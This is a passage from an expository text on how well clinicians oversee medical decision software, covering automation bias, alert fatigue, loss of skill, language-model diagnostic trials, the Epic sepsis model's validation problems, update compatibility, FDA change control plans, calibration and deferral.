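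The model doesn't account for what doctors prescribe instead or how serious each error is. A doctor who rejects a sound prescription for amoxicillin will often choose another antibiotic that works, and one who rejects a bad prescription may replace it with another bad one. If one of the 12 errors the doctors caught was a penicillin for a patient with a dangerous allergy to it, and they mostly replaced the 49 good recommendations they rejected with slightly worse drugs, the review was worth having even though it raised the error rate.

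The model also treats *d* and *r* as fixed. A more suspicious doctor will probably reject more advice of both kinds, and a doctor who hasn't seen an error for months may stop checking, so *d* could fall as the software improves. Finally, the model compares review with software working alone, but many hospitals are choosing between doctors with the software and doctors without it.

### Early trials

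Early trials mostly compared how clinicians performed with and without a program's help. In 1999, Charles Friedman and colleagues reported a study of 216 medical students, residents and faculty members who worked through difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two diagnostic programs, QMR or ILIAD. The right diagnosis was on their lists of possibilities in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards, a small but real gain.

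In 2005, Amit Garg and colleagues reviewed 100 controlled trials of decision support. Reminder systems improved clinicians' performance in 16 of 21 trials, but diagnostic systems did so in only 4 of 10. A doctor can check a reminder that a vaccine is due much more easily than a suggested diagnosis, which may explain part of the difference. Only 7 of the 52 trials that measured patient outcomes found an improvement.

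These results don't show *d* or *r*. To estimate them, researchers have to know when the advice is wrong, and they often plant the errors themselves.

### When the advice is wrong

In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti reported an experiment in which 30 residents interpreted heart tracings with and without a computer's reading. When the computer was right, seeing its reading raised the share of findings they interpreted correctly from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, they made the same mistake 68% of the time if they saw its reading and 35% of the time if they didn't. Doctors and software evidently make many of the same mistakes independently, so only the difference of 33 percentage points is a sign of automation bias.

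An experiment with mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, in a review of the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and saw a suggested rating for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

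| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a correct rating counts as a successful rejection, even the most experienced group had a *d* below one half. But the experiment probably overstates the danger in practice. Nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers.

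Software can also mislead by omission. Sánchez describes a study of ten readers from the British breast-screening service. For cancers the software had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it. They apparently took an unmarked image as advice that nothing was there. The study was small and deliberately included many software errors.

Physicians also defer this way to human experts. In another experiment Sánchez covers, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels.

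Despite automation bias, assistance can improve care. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which the readers had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). The readers presumably missed some of the software's errors, but the extra cancers they found more than made up for this. The trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

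Results across other kinds of cancer imaging are less certain. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. With AI assistance, clinicians detected 79% of cancers, up from 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of healthy patients, up from 82%, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

### Doctors with language models

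A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the image, but a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning to check a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient. Sánchez suggests this difference may be why language models have helped doctors less reliably than image software has, although no trial has tested the idea directly.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside the usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on treatment and other management decisions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and did not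 automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

Better design seems to help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, list their disagreements and comment on each diagnosis, then tested it with 70 physicians. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the model's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

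When the doctors answered first, seeing the analysis improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The model was also less independent than intended, which made it a poor check on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the model went first.

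In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Assistance from the AI software raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the software's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with the software's maker.

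*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 percentage points, twice the overall gap. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the model.

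Across the trials, language models help doctors a little on average. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small. Sometimes the models only save time. MedPage Today (2026) reports that in a trial of Prof Valmed, a certified medical language model, doctors who used it on written rheumatology cases were no more accurate but needed less time per case.

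### Measuring *d* and *r*

One recent study has enough detail to put real numbers into the model of review. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites passages to support its answers. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw CORA's answers and sources, and then kept or changed their own answers.

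Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved. The published counts also break down the results by whether CORA was right or wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| **Total** | **736** | **608** | **128** |

In the model's terms, *e* was 12.5%, *d* was about 0.34 and *r* was about 0.10. The physicians fixed 31 of CORA's errors but added 67 of their own, so together they were wrong 17.4% of the time. On these questions, that was worse than CORA alone but much better than the physicians alone, who were wrong 29.2% of the time.

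Stubbornness contributed more to the low *d* than automation bias did. In 61 of the 67 cases where CORA was right and the final answer was wrong, the physician had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt CORA's. Physicians also failed to fix 61 of CORA's errors, but they had started with the right answer and abandoned it after seeing CORA's advice in only 17 of these cases. In the other 44, they had also got the question wrong by themselves.

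The questions favoured the software. They had fixed answers and contained all the relevant facts, and the researchers used only those for which CORA rated the evidence from its search as sufficient, fewer than half of the full set. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient or ask about her allergies. But the experiment used a version of CORA built on a fairly weak model, Llama 4 Scout. The GPT-5 version answered 93% correctly on the larger set from which the researchers drew the questions, so doctors with the same *d* and *r* would have found it even harder to improve on.

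*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the pair did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. According to epocrates, pairs gained when the people were better than the model and lost when the model was better. The paper also reports that 75% of studies of advice from algorithms found that people were reluctant to follow it, and that experts were the most reluctant.

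Medical Economics reports the conclusion that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse. That is a fair summary of these experiments, but it doesn't always hold, since a reviewer who rarely intervenes and is usually right when she does will improve even very accurate software. It is harder to establish whether doctors can recognize the cases where they should intervene.

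### Do explanations help?

Showing doctors the reasons for a model's advice may do little to help them recognize bad advice. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 US clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Some saw predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw highlighted areas of the chest X-ray that had driven the prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. They should have been able to see from the highlighting that the model was using irrelevant parts of the image, but most didn't notice or didn't know what to make of it.

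CORA's citations helped doctors use good advice and made bad advice more dangerous. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept her own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

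A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the study recorded the physicians' impressions of the citations without varying the citations, so it can't prove that the apparent support caused the change. Still, this is worrying for any policy that relies on disclosure, because the physicians had the sources in front of them and read them closely enough to rate each one.

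The form of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists' accuracy did not improve significantly when a model gave a plain answer or a list of possible diagnoses, but it did improve when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning lets a doctor check each step, as MYCIN's explanations did, but a language model can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

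### When doctors ignore the software

The usual complaint about drug alerts is that doctors trust them too little. The alerts advise doctors to change or reconsider an order, and doctors usually reject the advice. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction alerts, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems.

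A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, because the rate of rejection, *ed* + (1 − *e*)*r*, includes both sensible rejections (the first term) and harmful ones (the second). At one large academic hospital, a system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden about 44 of the 48. Some alerts also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that was meant for hospital admissions but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

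Doctors who see too many useless warnings can start dismissing them with little thought, a tendency called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false allergy alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true ones. Suppose a woman with pneumonia has a penicillin reaction on record. The system would warn her doctor about it, but if this was the doctor's thirtieth warning of the morning and the first 29 had been pointless, the doctor might click past it.

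Nurses have described the same effect. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overriding alerts more often than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busy wards may have both more alerts and less attentive staff.

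Doctors can be selective when an alert is relevant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings overall, 96% when the patient had no record of having taken such a painkiller, and 40% when there was a record. That looks like judgement, although tolerating a drug once doesn't guarantee that the next course is safe.

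Clinicians can also neglect good advice from a language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial included 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Half of them had a version of GPT-4o that read their notes during the consultation and showed a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful.

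Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. The clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Because only 42 of the 1,000 alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, neglecting good advice could have caused far more harm than accepting bad advice.

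Clinicians who had the software were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. After adjustment, the difference slightly favoured the software but was not statistically significant. Failures were rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

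Clinicians in routine care have so far shown little of the wholesale deference seen in the mammogram experiment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments, but could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the specialists did little copying, but the notes would look much the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

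### When doctors lose the skill to check

An alert, sceptical doctor can still miss an error because she is out of practice. The first direct evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time. The software works well while it is on. Sánchez cites two trials in which it raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma found, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one of 1,058.

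In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI polyp-detection software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. In the three months before, the 19 experienced doctors in the study found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the drop is real, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would go home with none of their adenomas found.

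The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but three months is too short to show whether it lasts. Sánchez's search found no other study that measured loss of skill directly. Even if the finding holds up, a clinic that always has the software on might still find more adenomas than before. But its doctors would be worse at noticing what the software misses, which is their job when the software only assists them.

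Automation bias, alert fatigue and loss of skill can all lead a doctor to approve a bad order, but they are separate failures. In automation bias, she is able to recognise the error but trusts the software instead, so *d* is too low. In alert fatigue, she dismisses valid warnings, so *r* is too high. Loss of skill lowers *d* however hard she tries, and also makes her own answer worse when she overrules the software. A remedy for one can worsen another. For example, a pop-up that asks "Are you sure?" before she accepts a recommendation might counter automation bias for a week, then become another alert she dismisses.

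### Formal and meaningful review

A doctor's review of the software's advice is meaningful if her approval depends on what she finds, and formal if her approval is merely a required step. Passing the legal test in the US doesn't guarantee meaningful review. For that, the doctor needs at least time, information and competence, and the hospital needs evidence that she overrules the software when she should.

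The easiest factor to assess is whether clinicians have enough time to check the advice. If a pharmacist has to approve 240 of the adviser's orders in an eight-hour shift, she has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can properly check 96 at most, and her signature on the other 144 is little evidence that they are safe.

To check the software's advice, a clinician needs information that the software lacked or might have misread. A pharmacist who sees only the record the software used can't spot a wrong allergy entry, so she needs to be able to speak to the patient, or to someone who has. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, so a reviewer without an easy way to check is also less likely to try.

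Competence means being able to recognise a wrong answer without the software's help. A hospital can't infer this ability from a licence alone if the doctor has used the software for years. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform without the software and tracking how often they disagree with it, but no one has yet validated either as a measure of safety.

The rate of disagreement can at least show when clinicians' review is only nominal. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, imagines a clinic whose chatbot assesses suicide risk. Clinicians review only the cases it rates above a certain risk, and the clinic's records show that they accept 99% of its "low-risk" ratings. Xu argues that such a system is in effect autonomous, even if it is documented as assistive.

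A 99% acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians are failing to check the advice, since the software might be right 99% of the time. The hospital needs an independent estimate of the error rate, for example from experts who re-examine a random sample of cases. If the experts find that 2% of the advice is wrong and the reviewers reject only 1%, the reviewers must be missing at least half of the errors. The hospital could also estimate *d* by planting wrong recommendations in practice cases, and *r* by mixing in right ones. If a doctor catches only 6 of 20 planted errors, her approval does little to protect patients from wrong advice.

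### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Hospitals try training first, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial were still misled after 20 hours of it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without it.

Another idea is to make the doctor commit to an answer before seeing the software's, as critiquing systems did in the 1980s. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between this order and the reverse, though their trial was too small to detect a modest one. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% higher. Chanda's physicians all answered first, and CORA still led them to abandon a right answer in 17 of 48 cases. Answering first may preserve a doctor's skills, but these trials provide little evidence that it makes her much better at spotting bad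 advice.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, want to change the advice itself. They object that most "decision support" gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement, and prefer tools that support the reasoning, for instance by showing how a patient's condition is changing. This is close to the idea behind QMR. The proposal is appealing, but so far it rests on argument rather than trial results.

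The obvious remedy for alert fatigue is fewer alerts. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew and redesigned its system, which cut the volume by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept the remaining alerts. Other hospitals have ranked alerts by severity, required a reason for overriding serious ones, or used software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores. These approaches have worked at single sites, but a doctor who habitually ignores an important warning could train the learning software to stop showing it.

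A hospital can also make an alert very hard to override. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked clinicians from ordering warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic can raise its effect to dangerous levels. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group. But some patients needed both drugs. The researchers stopped the trial early after the block delayed treatment for four people, two of whom were waiting for the antibiotic.

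## Are predictive machine-learning models predictable enough to be overseen?

Hospitals can train doctors and reduce the number of alerts, but neither helps a doctor identify which particular answer to doubt. MYCIN could at least show doctors a rule to dispute, but a learned model usually can't, so they need another way to know when the model is likely to be wrong.

Predictive models are the simplest machine-learning software to examine because their output has a fixed form, such as a risk score from 0 to 100 or a label on an X-ray. Developers usually sell them locked, meaning their parameters don't change during use. A locked model gives the same output for the same input, and that output can't fall outside its set scale or list of labels.

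The errors of learned models are the hardest part of their behavior to predict. Getting the same output from the same inputs doesn't help the doctor very much, because no two patients supply exactly the same inputs. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a change in an image's lighting or orientation can be enough to produce a badly wrong answer. Limiting outputs to a fixed range doesn't help much either, since a score of 5 is well within bounds even for a woman who is about to develop sepsis.

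### A locked model in a changing hospital

A developer can find out where a model fails by testing it on past patients, but hospitals use it on new ones. The data a model receives in use may differ from the data used to develop it. This difference, called dataset shift, may change the model's accuracy even though its parameters stay the same. Hatherley describes some ordinary causes. A hospital might replace its record software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format, or a celebrity might announce a rare diagnosis, bringing in many patients who would not otherwise have visited a clinic.

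Imaging equipment can cause a shift without anyone in the clinic noticing. *The impact of updated imaging software* describes breast cancer models that use the output of an ultrasound technique. When the imaging machine's software changed, two of the models became more accurate and one became less accurate, although the models themselves hadn't changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of those in the British breast-screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. The audit didn't measure how much this variation affects AI software, so a clinic that buys a model would have to check for itself.

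Accuracy can also decline over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found a decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The pairs came from several fields, so the figure isn't an estimate for medical products.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that uses a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

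Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital.

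At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 admissions, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, which is about one useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on two choices Epic made in developing its sepsis model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it.

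*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 admissions to the same hospital. The researchers scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
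| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that a doctor was treating or testing for it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

When the researchers removed all data recorded after a doctor first suspected sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Its inputs had contained traces of the answer, a problem called label leakage. Part of the drop occurred because the record holds less information early in a stay. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had begun to act before the patient met the criteria, so the early predictions were the useful ones.

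A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published good results for patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies of 922,754 patients and found an overall accuracy figure of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need the help.

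### The second version

Epic released a replacement for its sepsis model in 2022. The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found that it beat the original at all four.

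| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second row should worry anyone who hopes that doctors will learn how the model behaves. A score of 20 is well above the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases at Michigan, but well below the one needed at Emory. If a doctor moves from Michigan to Emory, what she learned about the software could mislead her, even though the product has the same name.

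The alerts may have made the model look better than it is. A doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running the new version on 198,494 visits to hospitals around Boston with the scores hidden from the staff. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition researchers use most often. It stayed the same when they discarded predictions made after an order for cultures or antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they discarded those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test for poor circulation. They also found no decline in performance over the six months of the study. The new version seems to depend much less on the doctor's suspicions than the old one.

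They also tried two other standard definitions of sepsis. One counted 5,832 of the visits as sepsis and another only 2,366, so whether an alert was a mistake depended partly on which definition the researchers chose. The official start of sepsis may also not be the right thing to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the definition's starting point. At one setting in the Boston study, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before that point. If those eight cases are typical, many correct alerts arrive after a good doctor would have started treatment.

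By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Neither of the 2026 studies was designed to measure whether the model saves lives.

### How an update can make a better model more dangerous

Doctors learn where a model fails by working with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, for whom she still trusts it.

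Bansal and colleagues proposed a score called update compatibility, which is the share of the cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the new one is right on 930 but fails 45 of the old 900, the score is 855/900, or 95%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
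| Old model wrong | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| **Total** | **930** | **70** | **1,000** |

Compatibility is 855 ÷ 900, or 95%, but the update can still cause errors. Imagine a doctor who knew exactly when the old model was right, accepted its answer in those 900 cases and worked out the other 100 herself without a mistake. Before the update, she and the software made no errors. If she works the same way afterwards, they make 45, and she also spends time on 75 cases that the software now gets right.

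No real doctor knows a model that well, so Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. They gained 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 for accepting bad advice. They could also get the correct answer without gaining or losing money. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so to make money, workers had to learn which objects the program got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers received a version that was right 85% of the time. Their earnings improved if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than workers who had kept the weaker program. They eventually learned the new pattern, but in a hospital, mistakes made while learning it could harm patients.

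Ordinary retraining does little to keep a model correct on the cases it already got right. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 examples, then a second one from 5,000. The AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. Most real updates would involve a much smaller increase in data. They also found that the problem can be partly remedied by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old model got right. A developer can often gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a point, more compatibility means less accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a related trade-off in models that learn new categories, where protecting the old categories can leave the model worse at the new ones.

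For risk scores, compatibility also depends on each version's cut-off between high and low risk. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, show two models that both rank every patient correctly but have a compatibility of 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the new model's cut-off. They prefer to compare patients in pairs, one who had the outcome and one who didn't. Their measure is the share of the old model's correctly ordered pairs that the new model also orders correctly. In one of their examples, the old model ordered 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new one ordered 25 of those 26 correctly, a score of 96%. Training for this measure raised it by 0.019 in a test on intensive-care records, without a significant loss of accuracy.

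An update can do harm simply because a clinic keeps its old cut-off. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) describes a new version of a program that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The typical score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. In a clinic that kept its old cut-off, the share of people without tuberculosis whom the program correctly cleared would fall from 45.8% to 23.1%. For every 1,000 such people, that means 769 unnecessary follow-ups instead of 542. *Is a score enough?* (2025) points out that a radiologist may not even know there has been an update.

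Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a model's behaviour. He considers compatibility scores as one answer but thinks they have significant limits. In the table above, for example, a doctor who sees a compatibility of 95% knows that there are new errors but not which 45 patients to worry about.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

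The FDA uses predetermined change control plans to regulate later versions of a model it has approved. A manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

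According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. For a regulated version of the antibiotic adviser, a plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the resistance model each January on the past year's cultures |
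| Method | Test it on 5,000 cultures it hasn't seen, and release it only if it is at least as accurate as the old version, both overall and for dialysis patients |
| Effects | New errors may appear in cases that doctors have learned to trust, so release it only if compatibility is at least 98%, and tell users where the new errors are |

The last row is an example of what a careful company could promise. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FDA's recommendations are not legally binding.

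These plans are a sensible compromise, because the alternatives are to freeze a model while its patients change or to make the company reapply every year. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has published principles for adopting them in other countries. In the United States, the plans apply only to software the FDA regulates, so an exempt product, such as the ranking version of the adviser, can change without one.

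Hospitals can protect themselves to some extent. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends that they treat a model update as a change to a clinical treatment. This means keeping the version in use fixed, running the new one silently beside it, resetting the cut-off and keeping a way to return to the old version.

### Does a score of 20 mean a 20% risk?

A doctor who can't follow a model's reasoning can still use its output sensibly if she knows how much to trust it. A model is calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. For example, sepsis should develop in about 20 of every 100 patients it flags as having a 20% risk. The doctor can then expect about 80 of those 100 alerts to be false, though she can't tell which ones.

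To measure calibration, researchers group patients by score and compare each group's average predicted risk with the share who had the outcome. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. For Epic's second version, Dutta and colleagues found an error of 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition with the lowest error, only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so the average gap of five percentage points was larger than the average patient's risk. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk, though many people would read it that way.

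Calibration is also not enough. A model that gave every patient a 2.9% risk would have been perfectly calibrated in Boston but useless, because it could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Software that declines to answer

Another approach is deferral, which INTERNIST-1 used in an early form. A learned model can pass on the cases it is least sure of, and the more it passes on, the fewer errors it should make on the rest. With invented numbers:

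| Cases the model answers | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases left for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 |
| 800 | 16 | 2% | 200 |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 500 |

If the model answers 800 cases instead of 1,000, it makes 34 fewer errors and leaves 200 more cases for people to decide, which is probably worthwhile. Reducing its answers from 800 to 500 removes another 11 errors and leaves people 300 more cases.

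In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues reported a system that learned when to rely on a breast-screening model and when to rely on radiologists. In a test on past British mammograms, which did not affect any woman's care, the system would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and would have cut the radiologists' work by 66%.

Epic's second sepsis model contains a simpler form of deferral. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Wong and colleagues found that this excluded from 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan, and their accuracy figures omit those cases. The rule is easy to understand, and a doctor can foresee exactly when she will have no score to use, but it withholds the score from some of the patients who are sickest when they arrive.

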